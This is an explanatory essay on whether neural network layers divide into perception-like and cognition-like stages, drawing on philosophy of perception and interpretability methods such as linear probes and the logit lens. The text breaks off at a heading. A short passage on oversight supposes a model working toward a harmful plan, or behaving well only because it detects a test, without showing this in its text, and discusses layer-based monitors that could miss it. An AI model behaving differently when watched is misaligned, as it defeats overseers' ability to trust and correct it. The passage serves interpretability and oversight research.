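# Perception-like and cognition-like layers in deep networks

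## The question and the networks it is asked about

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a sequence of steps called layers. People often divide minds into perception, which registers what is there, and cognition, which judges, plans and pursues goals. Researchers have asked whether a network's layers divide in a similar way, with some registering the input and others holding more abstract or goal-related content.

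Suppose a language model, a network that produces text, receives the message "I feel great, I just took 8000mg of Tylenol". The message sounds cheerful but describes a dangerous dose, because Tylenol is a brand of paracetamol and 8,000 milligrams is twice the usual daily maximum for an adult. The cheerful tone comes mostly from the word "great", but recognizing the danger requires combining the number, the unit and the drug with a fact about safe doses that the message leaves out. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test with a similar message, whose writer seems unaware of the risk. The question is which layer represents the cheerful tone and which represents the danger. If the danger is represented later, the later layers may do a different kind of work, or the danger may simply take more steps to compute.

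Similar questions arise for a picture, a maze, or a request that a model ought to refuse. A more practical question behind them is whether someone who knows the layer can tell where a network's goals or values act.

### Layers, activations and depth

The smallest part of a network is a unit. *Neural network models and deep learning* (Kriegeskorte and Golan, 2019), a primer for biologists, describes the usual kind, which multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In the simplest networks, a layer is a row of such units working on the same inputs. For a list of inputs $x$, it computes $f(Wx + b)$, where $W$ holds the weights and $b$ the biases. Its outputs are called activations. They change with the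 input, while the weights stay fixed after training. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass.

Without the nonlinear function, each layer would compute weighted sums of weighted sums, and fifty layers could do no more than one. A nonlinear network with even a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can approximate any continuous function, given enough units. Deep networks have more than one hidden layer, and Kriegeskorte and Golan attribute their advantage to re-use: a later layer can build on features that an earlier one has already computed, so the network often needs fewer units and weights. This advantage gives no reason to expect perception in the first half of the layers and cognition in the second. Any such division that the architecture doesn't force has to come from training.

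A layer's depth is how far through the sequence of layers it lies. Researchers often give depth as a fraction, because layer 24 is a quarter of the way through a 96-layer model but three quarters of the way through a 32-layer one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the 2026 paper behind Anthropic's summary, samples 25 evenly spaced layers and numbers them on a scale from 0 to 100. Fractions make it easier to compare models of different sizes, though layers at the same fractional depth may do different work in different models.

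### Three kinds of network

A convolutional image classifier takes a picture as a grid of pixel values and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "teapot". Its layers consist largely of filters, small sets of weights that slide across the picture and respond to a particular feature wherever it occurs. A filter in the first layer covers only a few pixels at a time, so no activation there can depend on the whole picture. Filters in the next layer work on the first layer's outputs, so they cover a larger area of the picture, and this area keeps growing with depth. The progression from local to global features is therefore partly built into the design. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, writes more generally that depth lets networks compose complex concepts from simpler features "with increasing levels of abstraction".

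A transformer language model works on tokens. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a token as a word or part of a word, and gives an example of a German sentence with 12 words and 27 tokens. Given a text, the model returns a probability for every token that might come next. To write a reply, the software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass, so in the basic procedure a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes.

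The model first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that is the same whatever the surrounding text. Each position in the text has its own residual stream, a running sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the resulting vector into scores for the next token.

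A transformer layer, or block, has two main parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, begin with a simplified version, in which the attention output at position $i$ is a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share it contributes. In the full version, the model derives a query, a key and a value from each $x$, all of them vectors. It takes the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ to score how well they match. It divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in the key, then converts the scores into shares that add up to one. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share. Several attention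 heads do this in parallel in every layer, each with its own weights, so one head can link a pronoun to its noun while another links an object to its verb.

The second part is the feed-forward block, a small network that works on each position separately. It uses the same weights at every position but different weights in every layer. The original 2017 transformer had vectors of 512 numbers, eight attention heads per layer and 2,048 hidden units in each feed-forward block. According to Jurafsky and Martin, a language model may have from 12 to 96 or more layers.

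Attention in these models runs from left to right, so a layer can use only the text up to and including the current word. In the textbook's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the word "it" refers to the chicken, but if the last word were "wide", it would refer to the road. The model has not yet received the last word at "it", so the vector there may carry information about both the chicken and the road. The same limit applies to the Tylenol message. No layer can use the dose at the word "great", because the dose comes later in the text, but even the first layer can use it at the last word. An account of where a model represents the danger therefore has to specify a position as well as a layer.

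Information also cannot flow from deep layers back to shallow ones within a forward pass. Each layer uses the output of the layer before it, at the current position and at earlier ones. A late layer's conclusion can reach the early layers only through the text the model writes. For example, once the model has produced the word "warning", that word becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. So an early layer may well encode a judgement the model made earlier, because that judgement is now part of the text.

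Developers train language models in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token in a large body of text, often trillions of tokens for large models. Fine-tuning then turns this text predictor into an assistant by training it on more selective material, such as instructions with good answers or pairs of replies in which people preferred one. The difference matters for the Tylenol case because a pretrained model only has to predict what comes next, whereas an assistant has to respond to the person who wrote the text.

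The third kind of network, a policy network, chooses actions. Its input is an observation, such as the current screen of a game, and its output is a probability for each available move. The software carries out one move, the screen changes, and the network runs again. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. Kriegeskorte and Golan mention games and robot control among its successes. When the observation is an image, the first layers are usually convolutional, so the network begins much like an image classifier.

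A maze game makes the question about layers concrete. The walls and the prize both appear in the picture, but only the prize is something to reach. A network that plays well must treat the two differently somewhere between the pixels and the move, but this does not imply that it holds an explicit goal. Reward shapes the weights during training and need not be an input to a forward pass, so an experimenter has to look for a goal in the activations rather than assume one from how the network learned.

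### Why the layer would matter

Much of the interest in this question comes from the wish to oversee AI systems. Anthropic points out that people can usually read only what a model writes, while much of its reasoning is never written down. A model might work towards a harmful plan, or behave well because it has detected a test, with no sign of either in its text. If goals or values took effect at known layers, a monitor could watch only those layers, perhaps ten out of eighty. A developer could also try to change the model's values by adjusting the weights in those layers, with less risk of damaging its grammar or medical knowledge.

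A monitor that looked only at layers representing the wording of the Tylenol message might wrongly report that the user is content. Even if it found the danger represented in some layer, the model may not use that representation. Anthropic compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Changing the model's behaviour requires finding the layers where a representation affects the output.

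All of this requires access to the activations, which anyone with enough computing power has if the model's weights are public. Outsiders generally see only the text from commercial companies' closed models, so the companies themselves have to examine the activations.

### Border, gradual change or mixture

The two ends of a transformer differ by construction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that the vector at the start of the residual stream holds little information beyond the identity of the token at that position, while at the last layer a single matrix is enough to extract the prediction. Some change between input and output is therefore expected. The open questions are how that change proceeds from layer to layer, and whether the middle layers hold anything that belongs to neither the input nor the output.

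One possible answer is that there is a border between layers. Up to some depth, the activations would hold mainly what is in the input, and within a few layers this would give way to abstractions, plans or goals. There might be more than one border. The same paper similarly divides the layers into bands. It compares the middle band to a "global workspace", a term from a theory of the brain in which selected information enters a shared space that many processes can use. It calls the last band "motor" because that band serves the imminent output. The sudden appearance of the danger at, say, layer 20 would not be enough to establish a border. Other inferences, such as that a remark is sarcastic or that an unnamed city is Paris, would also have to appear at about the same depth. If each appeared abruptly at a different layer, there would be many small steps and no common border.

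The change might instead be gradual. Jurafsky and Martin describe transformers as building up richer representations of what tokens mean in context "layer by layer". The network might first connect the number with the drug, then represent the dose as large, then as harmful. Later layers would be more abstract than earlier ones, and any line between perception and cognition would be a convention. Experimenters who average over many inputs can mistake a sharp switch for a gradual change if the switch happens at a different layer for each input.

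The remaining answer is that the same layers hold both kinds of content, which the residual stream makes quite possible. Elhage and colleagues note that information added by a layer persists unless another layer actively deletes it. The vector has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so different kinds of information can lie along different directions. A direct path from input to output also bypasses every layer. A transformer with no layers could still predict "Obama" after "Barack" from the current token alone, and larger models keep this path. So the word "great" could still be readable at a depth where the danger is fully present, and attention could bring in the dose at a depth where the vector still consists mostly of the current word. The layer number would then be of limited use to a monitor, which would also need to know which directions to look at within the layer.

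## What would make a layer perceptual or cognitive

Calling a layer perceptual compares it with human perception, and philosophers disagree about what perception is. Beck's *Between Perception and Thought* illustrates the difference between perception and cognition with someone who sees the red lines on a COVID test and then judges that they have COVID. Seeing the lines is perception, while the judgement is part of cognition, which also includes reasoning, evaluating and deciding. Hardly anyone disputes examples like this, but there are several theories of what separates the two, and each implies a different property for an experimenter to look for in a layer.

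*Border Disputes* (Clarke and Beck, 2023) reviews five theories of what separates perception from cognition. Two have no clear counterpart in a layer, because one relies on what perceiving and thinking feel like and the other on a thinker's ability to give up a belief when there is strong evidence against it. The other three concern the format of a representation, its dependence on present stimulation, and the information available to a process. An experimenter can at least try to check these three properties in a network.

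### The format of a representation

Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, argues that perception and cognition differ in format. A representation's content is how the world must be for it to be accurate, and its format is the representation's own structure. A photograph of a cat on a rug and a sentence about the same cat can share much of their content but differ in format. Block holds that perception is by nature iconic, nonconceptual and nonpropositional. Cognition may sometimes have these properties, but it doesn't have them by nature.

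The definition of "iconic" that Block uses fits a thermometer better than a photograph, though the word roughly means picture-like. The height of the mercury and the temperature it tracks both come in degrees. Gross, in *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization*, adds the example of a subway map, where the spatial relations among the dots mirror those among the stations. By contrast, the words "red" and "green" don't mirror any relation between the two colours.

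For Block, a propositional representation is one that can serve in reasoning, which requires logical structure. Perception seems to lack this structure, which suggests that it is nonpropositional. As Beck puts the argument in a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, people can think of a thing as not red, or as either red or green, but they can't see it that way. Concepts are the elements of propositional representations, so perception would be nonconceptual as well.

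Evidence from infants supports the same conclusion. Before about eleven months, infants often show no surprise when a red object moves behind a screen and a green one comes out, yet they stare at a red disk on a green background. They apparently see the colours without applying colour concepts. Firestone and Phillips, in *Seeing fast and thinking slow*, reply that infants may be able to think about colours but not do so, and that generalizing from infant colour vision to all vision is risky.

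Some perceptual representations don't seem iconic in this sense. Being a face, for example, doesn't come in degrees, so it is hard to see how a graded representation could mirror that category. Gross considers dropping the requirement of degrees and requiring only that a family of representations mirror a family of things, as representations of speech sounds might. But the representation of something simply as an object doesn't seem to belong to any such family.

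Green (2023), in *The Perception–Cognition Border*, raises a related objection based on tracking experiments. People can typically follow about four moving objects at once, and mostly do not lose them when features such as colour change. Green infers that vision assigns each object a kind of pointer, which keeps referring to it as the record of its features is updated. The same pointer can attach to a red square now and a blue circle later. It works like the word "that" and does not resemble the object in any way.

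Beck's main objection is that some cognition may not need propositions. The long-tailed hummingbird often flies more than half a kilometre for nectar, and it has to return to each flower after the nectar refills but before a competitor takes it. To time its visits, the bird has to multiply the rate at which each flower refills by the time since the flower was last emptied. In experiments with artificial flowers, hummingbirds did optimize their visits in this way. The nectar is out of sight, so this is not perception, but Beck argues that the birds could do it using only thermometer-like magnitudes.

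Mental imagery, such as daydreaming about rotating Tetris pieces, raises the same problem. Block accepts that imagery is iconic and comes after perception, but replies that iconic material enters cognition inside a "cognitive envelope". Beck takes this to mean something like the sentence "My grandmother looks like this", completed by a picture. But the hummingbird may have no sentence-like thoughts to contain its representations of magnitude. Human infants also reason and decide, although they fail even basic tests of reasoning by elimination before 17 months. *On Block's delineation of the border between seeing and thinking* (Hill, 2024) also argues that much of cognition depends on iconic representations. Beck concludes that the format account separates propositional thought from everything below it, but doesn't explain the border between perception and the rest of cognition. This seems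 logically right to me, since a format found on both sides of a border cannot be what separates them.

On the format account, a perceptual layer would keep a map-like layout and a cognitive layer would represent logical structure. The first condition is too easy to meet. In a convolutional network, the activations form a grid that matches positions in the picture, regardless of what the network has learned. Such a grid can also represent a goal, as in a maze-solving network where a map-like layer marks the position of the prize. A transformer keeps one vector per token, in the order of the text, from the first layer to the last. Its activations also vary by degrees at every depth, so distances between them can match similarities between things. That would not make a layer iconic, because, as Beck points out in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the concepts people think with also have similarity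 structures.

Logical structure is a more demanding test. A layer would have to represent "the dose is not safe" as the denial of "the dose is safe", and experimenters can look for this by varying the negation in a prompt. Encoding the word "not" isn't enough, since the first layer receives that word directly. Unlike the input to human vision, a language model's input already consists of sentences, so there is little reason to expect its layers to progress from an iconic format to a propositional one.

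Philosophers also disagree about whether any layer would count as cognitive. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that language models, if they think at all, only associate one thought with another. On one theory they discuss, a step counts as inference only if it follows a rule that applies to the structure of the representations, whatever they are about. Millière describes the opposite view, that modern networks implement a "language of thought", an internal code with sentence-like structure. Finding that a layer represents the dose as unsafe would not settle the disagreement, because the model might have applied a general operation of negation or learned that "not safe" tends to occur near words like "harmful".

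### Dependence on the stimulus

Beck's own, simpler criterion is that perception needs present stimulation to keep it going and cognition doesn't. People can think about Times Square with their eyes closed, but they can't see it. Block objects that the simplest judgements about what one is seeing depend on the stimulus as much as the seeing does. Beck replies that the stimulus starts such a judgement but doesn't sustain it, because the judgement can continue after the eyes close.

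A harder case is the visual memory that keeps a detailed record for up to half a second after a stimulus. Beck's criterion seems to require counting this memory as cognition, which the philosopher Tyler Burge finds unacceptable. Clarke and Beck suggest that a defender of the criterion could allow a longer delay between stimulus and perception, but admit that it would be hard to choose a length that isn't arbitrary.

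To apply the criterion to a language model, one must decide what its stimulus is. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, write that a model trained on text "has no senses". It learns how words relate to one another and has to infer what a sighted or hearing person would perceive. Taken strictly, this means a text model perceives nothing, and one can at most look for a layer that processes tokens somewhat as the eye processes light.

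Whether a layer counts as perceptual or cognitive can depend on whether the stimulus is taken to be the current token or the whole prompt. In the sentence "We moored the boat by the bank," the vector at "bank" may, after some layers, represent a riverside, a meaning that comes from "moored" and "boat". If the stimulus is the current token, this meaning does not depend on the stimulus, so it counts as cognition. If the stimulus is the whole prompt, the meaning depends on it as much as the word's identity does, so it counts as perception.

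The current-token reading is practical because an experimenter can keep the word "bank" and change the rest of the sentence, or keep the rest and change the word, and compare the effects at each layer. But it classifies some things that resemble ordinary perception as cognition. Someone who sees their mother half hidden by a wall sees her as continuing behind it. Stimulation from the visible half sustains the representation of the hidden half, and on Beck's account the whole state can be perceptual. The words around "bank" might play a role similar to that of the visible half.

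On the whole-prompt reading, almost nothing in a language model counts as cognition. A forward pass computes every activation from the text and the weights, including any representation of the danger in the Tylenol message and any plan for the reply. The prompt also stays in the input while the model writes, so the model never loses the stimulus as a person does by closing their eyes. An experimenter could imitate that loss by deleting the dose from the prompt once the model has begun its warning, then checking whether the activations still represent the danger. If they did, the warning the model had already written might be sustaining that representation. An ordinary image classifier has only the current picture as input, so by this standard all of its layers are perceptual, including the one that outputs the category.

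It is safer to classify information by its source than to decide which of it is perception. Stimulus-driven content depends on the input at the current position, such as a word or image patch. Context-driven content is information at that position that comes from elsewhere in the prompt instead. In the example, the identity of the word "bank" is stimulus-driven and its riverside meaning is context-driven.

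### Capacities that belong to both

Block assumes that nothing is both perceptual and cognitive. Beck and O'Callaghan, in an article for *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, reject this and argue for a "soft border". On their account, a capacity is perceptual if a creature can use it in a way that depends on the stimulus, and cognitive if the creature can use it without the stimulus. Some capacities are both, much as the American vice president belongs to both the executive and legislative branches.

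Their examples include the rough sense of number, which people use both when they see about how many jellybeans are on a counter and when they work out whether 4 + 5 is closer to 8 or to 3. Beck cites a brain-imaging study that linked approximate arithmetic to the intraparietal cortex, and exact arithmetic to other areas, including the inferior frontal cortex. So estimating a sum with no objects in view seems to draw on the number sense, not just on exact number concepts. Visual imagery is similar, since much of the same machinery operates whether someone watches a couch go through a doorway or imagines it.

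The proposal also answers the philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn's objection that Beck's original criterion made perception nonconceptual by definition. People can keep the concept of a swan in mind with their eyes closed, so on that criterion the concept could never occur within vision. If one capacity can have both perceptual and cognitive uses, the concept can occur within vision as well as in thought.

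Applied to a network, this approach classifies a capacity by its uses rather than by the layer where it operates. Suppose a language model represents red along one direction in a layer's activations. It might use this direction both at the word "red" and at the end of "the colour of a ripe tomato", where the word doesn't appear. The same layer would then do perception-like and cognition-like work with the same representation, though the proportion of each could still change with depth.

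The proposal risks fitting any result, since a layer with both perceptual and cognitive content can always be described as a soft border. It becomes testable when applied to particular directions. If disabling the direction for red damaged both its perceptual and cognitive uses, this would support a shared capacity. Finding separate directions for the two uses would suggest two capacities that happen to occupy the same layer.

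### Access to information

The Müller-Lyer illusion shows two equal lines, one of which looks longer because of the arrow-like marks at its ends. Measuring the lines does not make the illusion go away. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used such cases to argue that perception is modular, meaning it works quickly and automatically and cannot draw on most of what a person knows. Quilty-Dunn's *Remnants of Perception* gives the everyday example of someone who is sure that a friend is in Belgium but can still see the friend's face on a Manhattan street corner.

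Psychologists have reported effects in the other direction, such as a grey banana that looks slightly yellow to people who know the usual colour of bananas. Others dispute these results. *Evaluating cognitive penetrability* (2025) raises the possibility that processing is so intertwined across brain areas that no clear distinction between perception and cognition remains. In a talk at Washington University in St. Louis, Henke proposed that the distinction is a continuum. Clarke and Beck caution that a border can exist without being sharp, since Canada and the United States are distinct countries even if some pebble between them belongs clearly to neither. By the same reasoning, a change spread over three layers of an eighty-layer model could still count as a border, unlike one spread evenly over all eighty.

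More recent architectural accounts allow thinking to influence perception within limits. Green holds that each perceptual process can use only a fixed range of variables. A process that computes an object's size from its distance and its image on the retina may respond to an expectation about the distance, but thinking cannot make it use hue. Thought has no fixed range, so a person choosing a restaurant or a college can consider whatever seems relevant. In Quilty-Dunn's version, perception has its own store of information, and attention can change what perception processes first without giving it access to beliefs.

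Quilty-Dunn also argues that limited access explains the border better than format does. The test case is visual working memory, which holds visual information for a few seconds. Converting a word into a mental image takes a second or more, so a change of format between vision and this memory ought to be slow. But in experiments with coloured squares, each additional item took only about 50 milliseconds to store. The contents of this memory also affect perception directly. People who remember the direction of one stream of moving dots see a second stream's direction as shifted away from the first. These results are fairly good evidence against a change of format, though Block could reply that vision passes on iconic material quickly and that concepts are added later.

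The weakness of the architectural accounts is that some cognitive systems also have restricted access. Clarke and Beck mention systems for navigation and mental arithmetic. The number sense handles only numerical information and produces illusions that persist even when people know they are illusions, yet people use it to calculate as well as to see.

A network's design can restrict how its later layers influence its earlier ones. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, notes that the visual cortex sends roughly ten times as much information backward as forward, and that deep networks have nothing comparable. A transformer's late layers can affect its early ones only through text the model has already written, so the early layers are encapsulated from the late ones, as Fodor's account would require of perception.

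But this proves very little, because the restriction fits a border at any depth. Layer 40 has no access to layer 41, just as layer 1 has none to layer 2. The restriction also holds in an untrained network with random weights, which has neither perception nor cognition in any useful sense. Quilty-Dunn's version is just as easy to satisfy, because every layer, from first to last, has a private store in the weights of its feed-forward block, which no other layer uses.

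A more informative test would check whether a layer fails to use information available to it. Suppose a prompt explains that the writer always uses "great" to mean "terrible", and later contains the sentence "I feel great". Attention lets even early layers at "great" use the explanation. If these layers still represented a cheerful mood while later ones represented misery, the result would somewhat resemble the Müller-Lyer illusion.

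The experiment would still need a control, because the model may need several layers to work out what the explanation means, and an earlier layer may be unaffected only for that reason. The experimenter would have to show that the activations at the explanation already represent the new meaning of "great" at that depth. Green's account suggests a similar experiment, in which the experimenter instructs the model to judge restaurants by noise and then by price. This would test whether the instruction changes which properties a layer combines, or only how strongly it represents them.

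### Signatures of perception

Block also uses experimental signs of perception that do not depend on the format account. The most important is adaptation. After someone stares at a blue surface for a minute, the next thing they see looks yellower, and after they look at happy faces, a neutral face looks angry. Another sign is pop-out, where a red flower in a field of blue ones is easy to spot, but a prime number among other numbers probably isn't. Firestone and Phillips ask whether artificial systems also show these signs.

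What would make a layer perceptual or cognitive depends partly on the type of network. A standard image classifier with fixed weights keeps nothing from one picture to the next, so none of its layers can show an aftereffect. A language model could show one within a prompt. After fifty cheerful sentences, for example, a layer might represent a neutral sentence as gloomy. But a model trained to predict text has learned that cheerful passages tend to stay cheerful, which could instead make the layer represent the sentence as more cheerful. Either result might reflect what the model learned about prose rather than anything like adaptation in the eye or brain.

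Researchers measure pop-out in people by search time, but a forward pass runs through the same number of layers for every input, so networks need a different measure. An experimenter could test whether the odd item stands out at the same layer however many other items there are.

Failing to find these signs would not rule out perception. Block is less certain about robots than about living perceivers. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he doesn't treat adaptation as essential to perception, but he takes the fact that people do not adapt to expensiveness or immorality as evidence that they judge these properties rather than see them. It is unknown whether a similar contrast would separate descriptions from values in a network.

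### Abstract, output-directed and goal-related content

Descriptions of layers as cognitive often combine several properties. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes four functional levels. The lowest, the "Perception Layer", covers scanning the context and extracting explicit facts. The highest, the "Application Layer", covers creativity, social interaction, goals, norms and the selection of actions. These names describe functions, and one function may draw on many of a network's layers. A network can also have abstract content, preparation for output or goals without the other two, which the grouping makes easy to overlook.

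Content is abstract when it stays the same across inputs that differ on the surface. Suppose someone asks a language model to count the commas in a French passage and answer with a numeral. The model may represent the passage as French, whatever words it contains. That content is abstract, but the answer doesn't depend on it, and it isn't one of the model's goals.

Output-directed content is information about the network's upcoming outputs or actions. If a prompt contains a meaningless string of characters and then repeats all but the last character, a model can predict that character by copying it from the first string. The model then represents a particular upcoming token, with no abstraction and no goal beyond the prediction it was trained to make.

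Goal-related content concerns an outcome that the network's behaviour tends towards. In a maze, the prize might be in the top right corner while the only open path starts to the left. A representation of the prize's position would be goal-related, but a position in a picture is hardly abstract, and it doesn't determine the next move without information about the walls. An experimenter would also have to show that the network uses this position and doesn't just represent it. The same caution applies to values in language models, because representing that people dislike something is different from treating it as unfavourable.

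The theories of the border between perception and cognition do not use goals as the criterion. In the French passage, for example, the language is context-driven at most positions, so it could meet the current-token test for cognition without involving any goal. Beck notes that thermometer-like magnitudes can encode utilities (how much each option is worth), so content that drives a choice, as in the hummingbird example, can have the format that Block assigns to perception. Evidence that late layers are more abstract, or closer to the output, is therefore weak evidence that they contain the network's goals.

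### Whether layers build on simpler concepts

All of these tests rely on the assumption that layers represent something, and researchers usually also assume that later layers combine the simpler concepts of earlier ones. Duede doubts this second assumption. A deep network applies one function after another, but that doesn't mean it builds complex concepts from simpler ones, such as shapes from edges and animals from shapes. Researchers encourage the inference by using "layer" and "level" interchangeably, as though a later step in a calculation had to be a higher level of organization.

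One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts an energy property of materials. Its developers observed that the first layer grouped chemical elements much as the periodic table does, and that later layers responded more to interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of the field. Duede replies that they assumed the layers represent chemical facts at all, which they needed to show.

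Heat maps raise the same difficulty. A map of the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer may highlight an eagle's beak and white head, which suggests that the network recognizes eagles by their parts. But classifiers often rely on accidental regularities, such as the blurred backgrounds common in wildlife photographs. Pixel changes too small for people to see can also make a classifier confidently give an absurd answer, which would be surprising if it relied on beaks and heads.

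These are good reasons not to infer concepts from the order of the layers, but weaker reasons to doubt that a particular activation has a particular job. Duede distinguishes representation as correspondence with parts of the world from representation as an internal state that affects behaviour, and directs the doubts mainly at the first sense. An experimenter can test for representation in the second sense by changing the activation that supposedly stands for the beak and checking whether the network still answers "eagle".

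## How a division between layers is measured

Experimenters can either read a network's activations or change them and see how the output changes. Reading activations shows what information a layer holds, but experimenters have to change them to find out whether the network uses that information.

A small experiment can illustrate most of the measures. Each of four prompts opens with good or bad news ("Sam got the job" or "Sam lost the job"), continues "On the table there is some", and ends with "cake" or "mould". The experimenter records the activations at the last word. Anything in them that changes with the last word is stimulus-driven content, and anything that changes with the news is context-driven.

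### Measures that read activations

The most common measure is the linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from one layer. The experimenter runs the network on many prompts, stores the activations at layer $\ell$, labels each prompt, and trains the probe to predict the labels. The network's own weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used probes of the form

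$$\hat{z} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell + b)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector of activations, $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights and biases, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. One probe could predict whether the last word is pleasant, and another whether the news was good. For graded properties, a regression replaces the classifier. *Where meaning lives* (2026), for example, fits a separate regression at every layer to predict numerical values that people gave to features of words.

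High accuracy on new prompts shows that weighted sums of the activations are enough to recover the property. If accuracy rises with depth, it is tempting to conclude that later layers hold more information, but this doesn't follow. In a 50-layer image classifier, Alain and Bengio's probe for the object's category was wrong 99% of the time on the raw pixels and 31% of the time after the last block. Yet the last block had nothing to work with except what came from the pixels. If $X$ is the category, $Y$ an earlier layer and $Z$ a later layer computed from $Y$, then

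$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The later layers had only made the category easier to read. A single position in a language model is different, because attention can bring in information from elsewhere in the text. If a probe for the news improves with depth at the word "cake", the information may have just arrived, or it may have been there already in a less convenient form.

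Low accuracy from a linear probe is weak evidence that a property is absent. As *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, it shows only that the property is not linearly readable at the chosen point.

A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another:

$$v_\ell = \bar{h}_\ell^{\,\text{pleasant}} - \bar{h}_\ell^{\,\text{unpleasant}}$$

The bars stand for averages over many prompts. Scaling this difference-of-means direction to length one and taking its dot product with a new activation gives a score for how far the activation lies towards the pleasant side. The method doesn't require training a classifier, but the direction includes everything that differs on average between the two groups. If the pleasant sentences are also shorter, part of $v_\ell$ will represent length. Crossing the words with the news, so that "cake" and "mould" each follow good news half the time, removes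 one such problem.

Representational similarity analysis looks at how a layer arranges a whole set of inputs. van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025), in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, divide it into four steps. The experimenter obtains an activity pattern for each input, computes the dissimilarity between every pair, compares the resulting matrix with another one, and estimates the uncertainty of the comparison. One measure of dissimilarity is the squared distance:

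$$D_{ij} = \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

A set of $n$ inputs gives $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. A layer that represented only the present word would place the two "cake" prompts close together and far from the two "mould" prompts. The experimenter can write this prediction as a matrix, with 0 for pairs that share a word and 1 for the rest. They can then make a second predicted matrix for the news and correlate the layer's matrix with each.

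These matrices do not refer to individual units, so the method can also compare layers of different sizes. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists comparisons between stages of processing in one model among the method's uses. A high correlation shows that two layers emphasize the same distinctions. The method can easily miss an important property that accounts for little of the variation. For example, a single direction for danger might barely affect the distances between prompts.

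Intrinsic dimension can be measured without labels. A sheet of paper rolled into a spiral occupies three dimensions, but two numbers are enough to locate any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is two. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced an estimator that needs only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a network, each point is the activation vector for one input.

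The estimator relies on the fact that the volume of a ball in $d$ dimensions grows as its radius to the power $d$. If the points are evenly spread nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second-nearest. The probability that it lies within a fraction $1/m$ of that radius is therefore $m^{-d}$. Writing $\mu$ for the ratio $r_2/r_1$ and $F(\mu)$ for the proportion of points with a ratio no larger than $\mu$, this gives

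$$1 - F(\mu) = \mu^{-d}, \qquad d = -\frac{\log(1 - F(\mu))}{\log \mu}$$

The experimenter computes $\mu$ for every point, sorts the values, plots $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log\mu$, and fits a straight line through the origin. The slope estimates $d$. A rough version uses only the median ratio, where $F$ is one half, so $d = \log 2 / \log \mu_{\text{median}}$. A median of 2 gives one dimension, and a median of 1.07 gives about ten.

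A few extreme ratios can badly distort the fit. On an artificial dataset with 20 dimensions and many outliers, Facco and colleagues estimated 6.05 dimensions using all the points, and 22.16 after dropping the 10% with the highest ratios. The estimate also depends on scale, because a larger sample brings neighbours closer together and makes small, irrelevant variations count as dimensions. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) reduces this dependence by also using more distant neighbours.

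Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, applied that version to 10,000 passages of 20 words each. They found a peak in intrinsic dimension, after which the layers turned towards predicting the next word, sharply in one family of models and more gradually in another. They also computed the participation ratio, a linear measure of dimension:

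$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here each $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one principal direction. In one model, a layer's intrinsic dimension had a correlation of 0.90 with how well that layer predicted human brain activity, while its participation ratio had a correlation of −0.05. So a conclusion about layers can depend heavily on which measure of dimension one uses. Both measures describe how many dimensions the activations vary in over the chosen inputs, not what the activations represent.

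The logit lens translates a layer into the model's vocabulary. It applies the model's final step, a normalization followed by the fixed matrix $W_U$ that scores the next token, to an earlier layer, as *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) sets out:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The lens shows the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream, so it is most useful for output-directed content. But a token that ranks highest at layer 10 may rank lower in later layers, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out, and information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes could recover information about first letters from a direction that couldn't be decoded with $W_U$.

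The logit lens also favours some tokens over others until very late in the network, and it works poorly on certain models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) addresses this by training a correction for each layer. The correction makes the predictions more reliable, but it is a kind of probe, so it needs the same controls as other probes.

### Measures that intervene

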